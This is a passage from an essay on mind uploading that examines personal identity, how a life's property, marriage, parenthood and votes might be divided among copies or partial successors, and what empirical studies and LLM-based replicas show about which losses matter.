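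If converted people had neither standing nor carry-over, a criminal could gain more by converting someone than by killing them, because a murderer doesn't acquire his victim's skills. An abductor who turned Mara into software would own something that can teach, plan and remember, and the law would protect his ownership. Giving her standing without carry-over would remove most of this reward, but her relatives would still have a motive to convert her, because they inherit as soon as she is legally dead. Many legal systems stop killers from inheriting from their victims, and the same rule could cover relatives who arrange a conversion.

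A fresh grant could also let volunteers convert to escape a debt or a long prison sentence. Somebody who owes 500,000 and owns nothing could leave the creditors with an empty estate and start again with the same memories and talents. Carry-over prevents this, which is one of its main advantages.

Carry-over has its own danger, because the abductor may control everything Mara's successor sees and can do. He might threaten to switch it off unless it signs over the house. He might also edit it until it wants to sign, which would make its testimony in his favour worthless. A court can deal with some of this by cancelling any sale, gift or vote the successor made while he had control. The court should also move the successor to an independently run computer and compare the successor with the earliest scan before letting it make big decisions. A difference would call for investigation but wouldn't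 prove tampering, because the successor might have changed for ordinary reasons since the scan.

None of this works well against a state that carries out the conversions and also chooses the independent host. Even with a private abductor, moving software usually means copying it. If the abductor leaves his own copy running, the court will have to deal with two successors who both remember being Mara.

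## When there are two claimants to one life

In Version C, somebody scans Mara while she sleeps and leaves her body unharmed. On Monday morning she wakes in her own bed and her successor wakes in a computer, remembering the same wedding, the same mortgage and the child's last bedtime story. Both sincerely claim to be Mara and want to go home.

A destructive scan can lead to the same kind of dispute. Suppose Mara chose the scan in Version A, her body is gone, and the company carelessly runs her file in two data centres, one in Leeds and one in Oslo. Two machines now claim her place. In both cases, assume that the successors can feel and that the scan lost nothing, so that neither claim fails for a reason unrelated to the duplication.

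### Why they can't both be Mara

Numerical identity is transitive, which is why the old general was a problem for Locke's test. If the woman at home and the machine are both the Mara who went to bed on Sunday, then the woman at home is the machine. But she can be making toast while the machine is doing something else. The Oxford Uehiro Centre notes that one of the minds produced by Watanabe's split-brain procedure could die while another lived on, which couldn't happen if they were the same person.

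The Centre compares the procedure to an early embryo splitting into identical twins, as about 1 in 200 do. The twins are two different individuals, so the embryo can't be both of them.

This argument doesn't depend on whether identity consists in memory, the body or the brain. Anyone who says both claimants are Mara has to give up the transitivity of identity or change what counts as one person. The argument leaves open whether one of the two is Mara and, if so, which one.

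### Nozick's rule

Nozick's closest-continuer rule is an attempt to answer that question. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, set it out as a decision procedure. A continuer is any later thing with some claim to be the earlier one, and the procedure asks three questions about it:

1. Is there any continuer at all? If not, the earlier person no longer exists.
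2. Is any continuer close enough? If not, the earlier person no longer exists. When a ship burns to ash and a shoal of fish happens to follow its planned route, nobody thinks the fish are the ship.
3. Is one continuer clearly closer than all the others? If so, that one is the earlier person. If two tie for closest, neither is.

Nozick deliberately didn't say what closeness consists of. He pictured it as a weighted sum of dimensions such as memory, character and body, and thought people could choose different weights. On his view, Mara's weights help determine who she actually is, as well as who she thinks she is. Two people could therefore go through the same procedure and correctly give different answers about which resulting person was them.

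In Version C, no choice of weights could put the machine ahead of the woman at home. Both have all of Mara's memories and character, but only the woman has Mara's body and brain. If Mara gave memory and character 90% of the weight and her body 10%, the woman would score 100 and the machine 90. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, applies the rule to a harmless scan and also concludes that the biological person is the one who continues.

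But if Mara gave her body no weight, both claimants would score 100, and under the rule neither would be Mara. She would have lost her identity in her sleep because a stranger copied her and she didn't think her body mattered to who she was. Nozick could break the tie by counting small differences, such as which of the two was the model for the other, but only if Mara's weights allow for it, and she may not care which came first. It would be very strange for a registrar to take away a woman's house on these grounds, so her own weighting shouldn't count against her here.

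The weights matter more if the scan damages the woman's memory. Suppose she keeps half of her memories and all of her character, while the machine has everything except the body. If Mara gave memory 60%, character 20% and body 20%, the machine would win by 80 to 70. If she gave them 30%, 30% and 40%, the woman would win by 85 to 60. An official who took Nozick's view would need a record of Mara's weights from before the scan, since each claimant would later have a reason to remember them differently. Even with a record, the official might hesitate to take an injured woman's home just because she once rated her memories highly.

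For the machines in Leeds and Oslo, the answers to the first two questions are yes, assuming that a faithful emulation is close enough. The machines then tie on the third question, so neither is Mara. Brown thinks that ties may be rarer than philosophers suppose. When surgeons divide a brain, for example, the left half usually contributes more to language, so it may be the closer continuer. Two runs of one file don't differ in this way. The company may have started the Leeds machine a second earlier, but that wouldn't break the tie, because Nozick requires the closest continuer to be decisively closer than its rivals.

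The standard objection, which Olson also raised, is that a person's survival shouldn't depend on whether somebody else exists. Under the rule, the Leeds machine would have been Mara if the computer in Oslo had failed to start. The rule could also be dangerous, because it gives the Leeds machine a motive to become Mara by having the Oslo machine deleted.

Brown admits that the ban on branching is arbitrary but accepts it because he thinks it gives the right answer in most of the difficult cases. An official who used the ban to assign a person's place in society could remove the motive to delete a claimant by comparing the claimants as they were on the day of the conversion and ignoring any later change in how many there are.

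### Two does not equal zero

Derek Parfit thought the objection showed something more important, that identity isn't what people should care about. He started from the fact that people can survive the loss of half their brain. Imagine that surgeons move each half of Mara's brain into a different body, and that each half has enough of her memories and character to carry on her life. If only one operation succeeded, most people would say that she had survived. If both succeed, she survives as one of the two people, as both, or as neither. Choosing one would be arbitrary. She can't be both, because two people identical to her would have to be identical to each other. That leaves neither, but if that meant she had died, two successful operations would have failed to save her when one would have been enough.

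Parfit accepted that Mara would be neither person, but he denied that this was anything like death. He argued that what matters is Relation R, his term for psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, Relation R can hold between Mara and more than one later person, and it holds between her and both of the people who wake up. In his view, she should therefore regard the division as about as good as ordinary survival.

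Brown objects that if Relation R is what matters, Mara should want as many copies as possible, yet nobody would care whether there were a million of them or a million and one. But Parfit only needs to say that Mara has what she should want as long as at least one person continues her mental life. Brown thinks even this version implies that a spare copy is a good thing to have. He doubts that it is, because he would die anyway and the copy's experiences wouldn't be his.

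Parfit's argument helps Mara decide what to fear, but a registrar can't use it to decide who owns the house, because both claimants have Relation R to her. It does give a reason not to pass the whole estate to her heirs just because Leeds and Oslo are tied. If one faithful successor would have been entitled to Mara's place ahead of her heirs, the existence of a second shouldn't destroy that claim.

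### The branching view

Some philosophers would rather keep the concept of identity and allow it to branch. Wiley and Koene propose that when the biological brain survives a scan, one mind splits into several descendants, none of which ranks above the others. According to Brown, Michael Cerullo argues that older theories of identity can't account for uploading, so we should be willing to accept branching identity.

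Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, compares the event to cell division, which leaves two cells and no original. He thinks people should ask who each of the two used to be, rather than which one Mara will become, because memories are only of the past. On this view, both used to be Mara, and personal identity is a one-way relation from a later person to an earlier one. The woman and the machine can each have this relation to Sunday's Mara without having it to each other, which avoids the problem with transitivity.

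Wiley also objects to the usual reason for calling the machine a copy. People imagine being scanned, expect to find themselves still in bed, and conclude that the machine is someone else, but they are imagining only the woman's experience. The machine would remember lying down in the same bed and waking somewhere new, and Wiley sees no reason to count her experience as evidence but not the machine's.

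That is a fair criticism of the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that the two are equal in every way. The woman still has the brain and body Mara had on Sunday, which settles the matter for anyone who thinks people are organisms or brains. Wiley's argument works only for someone who already believes identity is psychological. Brown rejects branching for a different reason. He thinks that if anything is essential to the idea of identity, it's that there is only one of me. But many participants in an experiment by Woike and colleagues identified the original with both continuers, so branching may be less foreign to ordinary thinking than Brown assumes.

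*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) mentions two other ways to keep identity in branching cases, the worm view and the stage view, which the philosopher David Wallace considers the main candidates. On the worm view, a person is the whole of a life stretched out in time, and two people can share an early part as two roads can share a bridge. There were then two Maras all along, and both signed the mortgage. Oddly, this means that the number of people who signed it depends on whether someone uses a scanner to copy Mara twenty years later. On the stage view, a person is strictly a brief stage of a life, and "I was Mara" is true if the present stage has the right links to one of hers, so both claimants can say it truthfully.

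Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, rejects David Lewis's version of the idea that several people share one early life. He prefers to distinguish a type from its tokens, as people distinguish a novel from its printed copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, like a novel, and that a person could then have as many instances as a book has copies. Wiley accepts the comparison but adds that the tokens soon stop matching. Once the woman and the machine have had different experiences, they are two types with a shared past.

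Walker's main argument is that a theory of identity that forbids branching has serious moral problems, especially for criminal punishment. Suppose a man steals money, undergoes a destructive scan and has his file run on two computers. If a tie between the machines means that neither is the thief, no one can be punished. A debtor could escape a loan the same way. The branching view avoids this, because it holds that each machine used to be the person who took the money or signed the loan.

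For an official, the branching view and Parfit's view have much the same practical result in most cases. On both views, each claimant continues Mara's life in the way that matters, but neither view determines who may live in her house. Wiley more or less admits this when he says that if somebody secretly copies a person who wanted only one successor, the remaining problem is for lawyers, not philosophers.

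### Whether one copy can be spared

The quickest way to end the dispute would be to go back to one claimant, and an official might think little would be lost if the two were just alike. The physicist Adrian Kent examines the idea behind this in *Replication Ethics*. He imagines a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds with just enough time left to scan their brains. Programmers can then emulate the life of one of them, Alice, many times, or emulate the lives of many different people once each. Every emulation lives in a sealed computer, affects nobody outside it and doesn't know about the others.

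Kent describes two intuitions about this choice. *Replication futility* is the view that running Alice's life a thousand times is no more valuable than running it once. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that the repeats are worth less than the lives of a thousand different people. He doesn't claim a fully satisfactory answer, but he finds it hard to give up the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. He also says that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be little more grateful to hear that the same year would run in duplicate. Small differences shouldn't change this much. If a second identical life adds nothing, a second life in which one patch of red briefly looks slightly different can add very little.

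Bostrom and Shulman (2023), by contrast, tentatively propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, the pain of two identical successors is twice as bad as the pain of one. Someone could accept this claim about experience and still share Kent's doubts about the value of repeating a good life.

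Neither of Kent's intuitions would justify deleting a claimant in Version C. His Alices stay identical because their computers are sealed and the programmers give them the same inputs. The woman and the machine begin to differ as soon as they wake, and by Friday the machine may have spent four days trying to reach a child who won't speak to it. Kent is also asking what is worth creating, but a being that already exists and wants to continue has a further claim. He warns that arguments from similarity could become a polite way to dehumanise groups someone dislikes.

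The intuitions have more force just after a person is started on two machines by mistake. If the Leeds and Oslo machines are still running in exact step, whatever is interrupted by stopping one continues in the other. After a week apart, each has something to lose that the other can't preserve, so a company that discovers a double start should pause one machine at once and save its state.

### Dividing a life

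If both claimants will exist, somebody has to decide who gets what. Mara's house is worth 300,000 and she owes 60,000 on it.

| Rule | House and debt | Marriage | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biological original keeps everything | She owns the house and owes 60,000 | She stays married | She stays the child's parent |
| The first to wake keeps everything | The first to wake owns the house and owes 60,000 | The first to wake is the spouse | The first to wake is the parent |
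| Divisible goods are split | Each has 150,000 of the house and 30,000 of the debt | No answer | No answer |
| Each has standing, and one gets the place | One owns the house and owes 60,000, and the other can earn and own but starts with nothing | One is married, and the other is free to marry | One is the parent, and the other may ask for contact |

The rule that favours whoever wakes first is easy to apply but has little other merit, because the person at the controls decides the order. In Version C, an abductor could start the machine before Mara woke, and under this rule she would lose her house and family.

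Splitting the property equally would be unfair in Version C because the victim would bear the loss from the crime. Mara would lose 120,000, half of her share in the house, because somebody copied her in the night. If the abductor ran nine successors, an equal split would leave her with 24,000. People would have to guard against copying as they guard against burglary, and anyone who disliked a rich neighbour could use a scanner to ruin him financially.

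In Version C, the biological Mara should keep the place, and the successor should have standing. Under Nozick's rule and animalism, she keeps it because she is Mara. On the branching view, the machine continues Mara's life just as much as she does, so the reason has to be practical. Her spouse, her child and her bank are already dealing with her, and she did nothing to lose what she has. This is still very hard on the successor, which remembers earning the money and didn't choose its situation either. As in Version B, the abductor should pay for its upkeep, and it may need help to build a life of its own. If the child wants to know the successor, and a court thinks contact would do the child good, the ruling on the house is no reason to forbid visits.

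Mara's position is different if she orders the copy herself. We can then expect her to provide for it, much as a parent provides for a child. She can also put the terms in writing before the scan, so that both claimants will remember agreeing to them. If she believes the branching view, she has a selfish reason to make the terms fair, because she can expect her life to continue as both claimants.

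With the machines in Leeds and Oslo, there is no biological Mara to favour. If she left instructions naming the Leeds machine as her successor, it would be reasonable to follow them for her property, even if one rejects Nozick's claim that her own view helps to settle who she is. Without instructions, an equal split is the natural rule for the house. Each machine would have 120,000 after its share of the debt. The bank shouldn't lose out because its borrower was copied, so it should be able to claim the full 60,000 from either machine, though only once in total. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that closely related copies may share collective rights and responsibilities, just as a person today answers for what she did years ago.

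An equal split needs protection against further copying. Suppose the Leeds machine makes nine copies of itself before the hearing. If the court divided the 240,000 equally among the eleven claimants, the ten from Leeds would collect about 218,000 and the Oslo machine about 22,000. The court should instead divide the money by branch, as many inheritance laws do when a dead child's share passes to the grandchildren. The Oslo machine would then get 120,000, and each of the ten from Leeds would get 12,000.

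A marriage can't be divided in this way. Where the law allows only one spouse at a time, at most one machine can take Mara's place, and her spouse should have a say in which one, if either. No one should end up married to a machine that was chosen at random. The child's case may be easier than it looks, because separated parents already share a child's time, and the Leeds and Oslo machines could do the same if the arrangement suited the child. A court would have to consider what a 12-year-old can cope with, and two machines that both expect to fill the same parent's role may be too much.

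### When copies vote

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal and it passes by 5,100 to 4,900. If one of the losing voters had 201 extra copies who all voted as he did, his side would win by 5,101 to 5,100. A losing side needs one more copy than the margin of its defeat. If a copy costs 1,000 a month to run, running 201 of them for election day would cost only about 6,700.

The post *Ideas wanted*, on the discussion site LessWrong, asks what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could be copied. A commenter objected that giving every copy a vote would mean either severe limits on legal copying or a huge majority of copies without the vote. Bostrom and Shulman similarly write that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

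Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that a person who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. In effect, a person and everyone copied from them would have one vote between them. The losing voter and his 201 copies would each have 1/202 of a vote, and the proposal would still pass by 5,100 to 4,900. The rule immediately removes the gain from copying, but it becomes less fair over time. After twenty years the copies may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and it would be hard to justify still giving each of them 1/202 of a vote because of how they began.

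A society could limit copying instead. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and expect that the law would soon require permits or a bond large enough to support each child. The same measures could apply to copies, and would also protect payments such as a basic income, which a fast-growing population of copies could exhaust. But a bond does little to protect elections. At 12,000 a year for each copy, supporting 201 copies for five years would require a bond of about 12 million, and some people would pay that to win an important vote. A quota would work better, provided inspectors could find out what people were running on their own computers.

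A third remedy is a waiting period. If new copies had to exist for a year before voting, the cost of the 201 extra votes would rise from 6,700 to about 2.4 million, less whatever the copies earned. The copies would have to be running throughout that year, or somebody could store the files cheaply until the election. It would also have to be a calendar year, since a fast computer might get through a year of experience in a day. A longer wait costs more. It also gives the copies more time to form their own opinions, which makes it easier to justify giving each of them a full vote. A patient, wealthy person could still add voters, so a society with cheap copying would probably need a quota too.

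Sharing is a reasonable rule for a voter who made the copies himself, because he chose to divide his vote. It would be unjust to someone in Mara's position. If a thief ran 201 copies of her, she would be left with 1/202 of a vote through no fault of her own. Election-riggers could also exploit the rule by copying 201 of the winning voters once each and editing the copies to vote the other way. Each original would then cast half a vote for the proposal and each copy half a vote against it, so the proposal would fail by 5,000.5 to 4,999.5.

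A person copied without her consent should keep her whole vote, and the copies should wait before they get votes of their own. Bostrom and Shulman accept that copies from illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power, even though they have the same moral status as anyone else, because the limits reduce the incentive to make them. If these copies wait no longer than other new copies do, they aren't singled out for a crime they didn't commit.

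To avoid sharing his vote with his copies, a voter might pretend that somebody had stolen his file. He would gain very little, because he would have only one vote, and his copies would have none until the waiting period ended. With the Leeds and Oslo machines, the company made the mistake and no original remains to keep the vote, so each machine could cast half of Mara's vote until the waiting period ends.

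## When only part of the person is kept

In Version D, the successor has only part of Mara. This may be the usual case, since a scan misses much of what determines a synapse's strength, and a customer can save money by choosing a coarser model. Successors of this kind can differ greatly depending on which part is kept. One might remember the child's birth but not care what happens to the child, while another might love the child but not know the child's age.

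### Six kinds of loss

Suppose the scan loses the last 13 years of Mara's memories. The successor thinks it is 32 years old and doesn't recognize Mara's 12-year-old child. This is a loss for both the successor and the child, who no longer has a parent who remembers the bedtime stories. Mara's mortgage bank loses nothing, because it has the contract on file and never relied on her memory of signing it.

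Memory also includes knowledge and skills, which can survive when other memories are lost. A brain infection in 1985 left the British musician Clive Wearing with almost no memory of his past and no ability to form new memories, but he could still play the piano, and he greeted his wife with joy each time she came into the room. A successor with the opposite problem might remember every colleague but not the subject it taught. It might seem much more like Mara in casual conversation, but it couldn't do her job.

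False memories can do more damage than missing ones. If an engineer fills the 13 missing years with plausible guesses, the successor may sincerely swear that it repaid a loan that Mara never repaid. An official should find out whether anyone filled the gaps, and shouldn't penalise a successor for admitting that it doesn't remember.

A change of character mostly affects other people, because a short-tempered successor may feel normal to itself. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. His friends found him so different that they said he was "no longer Gage", but they didn't conclude that his belongings should go to his heirs. Mara's spouse might want a divorce from a successor that had changed this much, as people sometimes do when a living spouse changes, but such a change is a poor reason to take away the successor's savings.

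A successor without moral concern might recite every bedtime story but not bother to stop the child from running into the road. It probably wouldn't regard its lack of concern as a loss. Courts already limit a dangerous parent's contact with a child, and schools dismiss teachers who hurt pupils, but nobody claims that the parent or teacher has become someone else. The same measures could protect people from Mara's successor, but they are no reason to cancel what it owes. In John Protzko's experiments, people thought that someone who loses their conscience still owes their debts.

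A successor that feels nothing at all raises the question of whether it has standing, but a partial loss of feeling is different. The successor might still feel fear and pain but get no pleasure from food, music or company, and it would then bear most of the loss itself. People with severe depression may live like this for years, and they keep their homes and their right to vote. If anything, a successor in this state has an extra claim to treatment or repair from whoever botched the conversion.

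The historian Bess sets a very high standard for bodily abilities in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*. He argues that human consciousness depends on something close to a human body, with hormones, pain, hunger and lapses of attention. Without these, he thinks, a machine might have some sort of consciousness, but not a recognisably human one. He adds that a scan of one moment can't capture a person, just as a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth can't capture the symphony.

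The comparison with a symphony is weaker than it looks, because a brain, unlike a millisecond of sound, stores traces of what came before. Bess's point about the body is more serious, since a successor that never got hungry or tired might slowly come to care about different things. But this is hard to turn into a rule about rights, because people who can't move or eat without help keep all their rights, and employers often have to adapt jobs for them. If the successor can only speak from a box, the child has lost a parent who could give hugs, and the school may need to put a screen in the classroom.

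Bess also thinks that a successor would need friends, enemies, love and demands for reciprocity before it could be a person in the human sense. But relationships differ from memory or character because other people can end them. If all of Mara's friends refuse to speak to her successor, it is no less like her. A rule that made the successor's property rights depend on its relationships would let a spouse take its house by cutting off contact.

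### How people weigh the losses

Woike and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of loss matters to ordinary people. They recruited 1,525 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants imagined travelling by hyperspace or transporter pod and having an accident that would split them into two people, A and B. Each of five features went to either A or B: body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Where A or B lacked a feature, they received that feature from a randomly chosen person of the participant's age and gender, so both arrived as complete people. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible ways to divide the features.

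In Study 1, 704 people divided $100,000 of insurance money between A and B before the split. The most common choice was to give each half. Participants also gave more to whichever person had their memory or their psychology, by about the same amount for each. The other three features made no reliable difference. But the task gave people an easy way to be fair, and 87 of them used the money to make up for what one person had lost, which the instructions didn't ask for.

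Study 2 removed the option of sharing. A distant relative had left an estate that nobody could divide or sell, and 821 participants had to name either A or B as sole heir. Woike and colleagues fitted the choices with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a score into a probability. B's score starts at −2.39. It rises by 2.25 if B has the participant's memory, 1.32 for psychology, 0.45 for body, 0.37 for friends and 0.17 for possessions. If the total is *s*, the chance that a participant names B is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

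| What B has | Score | Chance that B inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | −0.14 | 47% |
| Everything except memory | −0.08 | 48% |
| Memory and psychology | 1.18 | 76% |
| Psychology only | −1.07 | 26% |
| Body, friends and possessions | −1.40 | 20% |
| All five | 2.17 | 90% |

The top two figures cover the same split, memory against everything else, with A and B swapped. Both are chances for B, and they don't add up to 100% because participants leaned slightly towards A whatever each person had. Averaged over the two positions, the person with only memory wins about 49% of the time, so memory counted for about as much as the other four features combined. The effect of possessions was too small to distinguish from chance.

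The last row is a reason for some caution because, according to the formula, about one participant in ten would leave the estate to a complete stranger even when B has all five features. Some people were probably answering carelessly or had reasons unrelated to which person was more like them.

Some participants identified with both A and B, most often when one had their memory and the other their personality. This violates the transitivity of identity, but it may only mean that when the mind is divided, people see each as partly themselves and don't feel they have to reject one.

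The main limitation for Version D is that participants chose between rivals. A successor with only Mara's memories might have a better claim than a rival with only her body, but still be too unlike her to take her place if there were no rival. Woike and colleagues leave the question of whether people require some minimum closeness to the original person for future research. Their participants also decided who should get their own inheritance, whereas a registrar must rule on someone else's.

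### Losing memory and losing conscience

In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) let participants reject every candidate. Each participant thought of someone close to them, such as a parent, friend or spouse, whom the researchers call the "partner". In the story, a mad scientist swaps the partner's brain with a stranger's. Some participants read that both patients think and act as they did before. Others read that both have lost all their memories, or that both have lost their consciences and no longer care about the people they used to love.

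The researchers then asked participants which patient was the real partner and gave them a practical choice. In Study 1, 290 people chose which patient to save when there was only enough medicine for one. In Study 2, 288 people could take one patient home, which meant leaving work to care for that patient full-time until they died.

| Participants who chose the patient with the partner's brain | No loss | Memory loss | Loss of conscience |
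|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: as the real partner | 76% | 63% | 51% |
| Study 1: to save | 81% | 86% | 67% |
| Study 2: as the real partner | 65% | 60% | 59% |
| Study 2: to care for at home | 76% | 61% | 63% |

Conscience seemed to matter more than memory in Study 1, but Study 2 did not repeat the result, and Everett and colleagues say they don't know why. In Study 1, 40% said that neither patient was the real partner after the loss of conscience, compared with 32% after memory loss and 18% when nothing was missing. The figure for no loss fell by 11 points between the two studies, even though both used the same story up to that question. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between memory loss and no loss in Study 1. With about 97 people in each group, differences of this size are weak evidence.

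The practical choices are more useful to an official. Memory loss didn't reduce people's willingness to save the partner's life, but fewer people were willing to give up work to care for a partner who had forgotten them. The comparison is rough because it uses two different samples, but it fits the idea that a shared past matters less to a duty to keep somebody alive than to a duty to live with them.

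Psychologists also disagree about whether experiments like this measure identity at all. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that when people say someone without a conscience is "not the same person", they only mean that he is very different, not that he is literally someone else. Lithuanian has separate phrases for being the same individual and being similar, and when researchers used them to clarify the question, participants were more willing to say that a man who had lost his memory was the same person. Everett and colleagues reply that their participants' sense of duty changed along with their judgments of identity, so the answers weren't only about similarity. That doesn't quite follow, since a wife may feel less obliged to nurse a husband who has become cruel without doubting that he is her husband.

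The two sets of experiments tested different losses, which may explain why they seem to disagree about memory and morality. Woike and colleagues replaced a whole personality with that of an ordinary stranger, who presumably had normal moral feelings, so nobody was left without a conscience. When asked about moral values separately, participants rated them less important to identity than memory or personality, but more important than friends or possessions. Woike and colleagues suspect that losing a conscience seems so drastic because it disrupts everything else, including how the person treats others. Their version of memory loss was also harsher, because the traveller has someone else's memories and may act on them, whereas the amnesiac in the brain-swap story only loses his own.

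Neither study involved a machine. Everyone in them ended up with a living human body, and the partner's own brain was alive throughout the brain-swap story. People who overlook missing memories in a living brain may be much less forgiving of the same gaps in a computer. The results help show which losses an official should look for, but not how much each should count in a ruling.

### The comparison with dementia

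A woman with advanced dementia may have forgotten her wedding, her children's names and the house she lives in, but she is still married and still owns the house. If she doesn't lose these things by forgetting, it seems unfair that Mara's successor should lose anything by forgetting.

Her illness does change some of her legal powers. She may lose her driving licence, and a court may cancel a contract she didn't understand. Somebody else may manage her money, but she still owns it. The law distinguishes between holding a right and exercising it, and a successor with large gaps in its memory could have a guardian on the same terms.

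Everett and colleagues suggest that families still see dementia patients as the same people while their moral character is intact, and say patients are "not themselves" when their behaviour towards others changes. That may be true of families, but it doesn't explain the woman's legal position, because some forms of dementia damage moral behaviour early, and people with those forms also keep their houses.

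A better explanation is that her living body already secures her place. Her doctors, neighbours and bank have dealt with one continuous human being since before she fell ill, so nobody needs her memories to know whose house it is. Mara's successor has no such history when it wakes up after a destructive scan. Somebody has to show why this computer, rather than any other, should have the house, and apart from the records of the scan, its memories and character are most of the evidence.

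The woman is protected by a history that other people can check, and a machine begins to acquire one as soon as they recognise it. This is a reply to critics who object that the distinction favours biological people over machines. Suppose the successor starts with all of Mara's memories, takes her place and loses half of them in a hardware failure five years later. By then the bank and the neighbours know which machine it is. It should keep its rights, just as she would have kept hers after a stroke. On this view, memory matters a lot when a successor first makes its claim and much less once others have accepted it.

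A body isn't always enough, either. Genetic genealogists took until 2015 to work out who the amnesiac Benjaman Kyle was, and his body helped because it carried DNA evidence. A successor with amnesia would need other evidence, such as an unbroken record of who held the scan and who ran it.

Gradual replacement is a harder case. If surgeons replace 1% of the brain each month, Mara might lose most of her memories in month 40, when 60% of her brain is still biological. Everybody would treat her as a patient with a brain injury. It would be very odd if she then lost her house in month 100, when the surgeons replaced the last 1%, although she hadn't forgotten anything more. Since there was never a day on which a new claimant appeared, an official should treat memory loss after a gradual conversion much as a court treats it in a living patient.

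The comparison can also weaken the successor's case. If the woman keeps her house only because she has the same living body, then even a successor with a perfect memory has no claim to Mara's house, as an animalist would say. After a destructive scan, the successor's claim rests largely on memory and character, so it would undermine itself by arguing that they don't matter. It might do better to point out that people also stand by a patient because she needs them and because they remember her, even if she doesn't remember them. Both reasons could apply to a damaged successor, but they support looking after it more than letting it own a house.

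Instructions that Mara leaves in advance raise a similar problem. Woike and colleagues mention a dispute about living wills, in which a person who dreads dementia may refuse treatment in advance, then develop dementia and enjoy life in ways she never expected. Mara might write that nobody should run a successor with less than half of her memories. Her authority over the successor is strongest if the successor is her, but the instruction applies only when the successor has lost so many of her memories that this is doubtful. If technicians have not yet started the machine, they should follow the instruction and leave it off. Once a contented successor is running, the instruction is no more a reason to delete it than an outright refusal of conversion would be.

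### Successors built from records

A successor built from records may keep even less of the person, because nobody has copied anything from the brain. The Terasem Movement, which staged the hearings about BINA48, has long been testing this method. Volunteers upload diaries, photographs, videos and answers to personality questionnaires to form a "mindfile". Terasem hopes that future software, which it calls "mindware", will turn the file into a conscious version of its owner. Martine Rothblatt has proposed that a panel of psychologists judge the result by assessing the person from the recorded material, interviewing the software, and deciding whether the two minds are comparable.

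The panel has no finished product to judge yet. Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and vice president of the Terasem movement's religious branch, reports in its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) that in 2024 developers merged the two websites for collecting mindfiles, but that no true mindware exists. He estimates that someone can build a strong mindfile in about five years at twenty minutes a day. That comes to roughly 600 hours, or about 0.2% of Mara's waking hours over 45 years. The file could capture a larger share of her than that, since a good diary entry can sum up a whole week. But she would choose what went into it, and Novoa warns that leaving out painful experiences might distort the resulting personality.

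A weakness of the test is that the psychologists would know Mara only from the records that went into the software. If those records left out that she sang to the child, neither the psychologists nor the machine could detect the gap, although her spouse would notice it in a day.

Better archives wouldn't necessarily make a copy more faithful. In the same issue, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge writes that his family imagined their old house, Bailiwick, was named after the circus owner James Anthony Bailey, until he learned of a local history that said Benoni Baley had built it in 1743. A faithful copy of a relative who never found this out should still believe the circus story. Software that used the archives to correct the mistake would be more accurate about the house but less like the relative.

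Language models have already made a cruder kind of replica possible. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the best-known attempt, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use the interviews to answer questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the replicas scored 85%. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the score is each replica's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when asked again two weeks later. If Mara repeated 80% of her answers, a replica with a score of 85% would match about 68% of her original answers.

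Replicas given only demographic facts about a person, such as age and gender, scored about 70%. Most of the score therefore comes from knowing these facts about Mara, and the two-hour interview adds about 15 points.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports weaker results from a large group of studies. The replicas' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's, accounting for about 4% of the variation. The replicas were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. They also differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than people do.

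A replica can have high accuracy and a low correlation at the same time. If 90% of people would say yes to a question, a model that always says yes is right about 90% of them, even though it uses no information about any individual. Correlation depends on whether the replica captures how people differ, and Mara's spouse would look mostly for those differences.

Even the 85% covers only questionnaires and similar tasks. *Identity from the Outside* points out that it doesn't measure whether a replica could pass for the person in a live conversation, whether close family would accept it, or whether it would change over the years as the person would. Nor does it show whether the replica feels anything. Predicting someone also isn't the same as being them. After twenty years of marriage, Mara's spouse might predict her answers better than any software without being Mara. A high score is therefore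 weak support for giving a replica her house, although a replica that turned out to have standing would have rights of its own.

### A cut-off or a sliding scale

Nozick's rule requires a continuer to be close enough to the original but doesn't define "close enough". An official could set a threshold, so that any successor with at least 70% of Mara gets her whole place and any other gets none of it. Everyone would know whether a successor qualified, and the bank would have one borrower.

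Any single score for how much of a person was kept can hide a gap that matters a lot for one right and very little for another. Suppose the official counts years of memory. The successor that lost the last 13 years has kept 32 of 45, or 71%, so it passes. It becomes the parent of a child it doesn't remember and the spouse of someone it may not remember meeting. If another scan loses Mara's first 25 years and keeps the last 20, that successor remembers the wedding, the mortgage and every bedtime story, but it gets no rights because it has only 44% of her years. Counting something other than years would change which successors the rule misjudged, but the score could still hide such gaps.

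A threshold also makes small errors very expensive. If the test can be wrong by five points either way, a successor that scores 69% might have kept more of the person than one that scores 71%, yet the two-point difference in their scores is worth 240,000. The company could train the machine on the test questions until it passed, and Mara's heirs would have just as strong a motive to make it fail.

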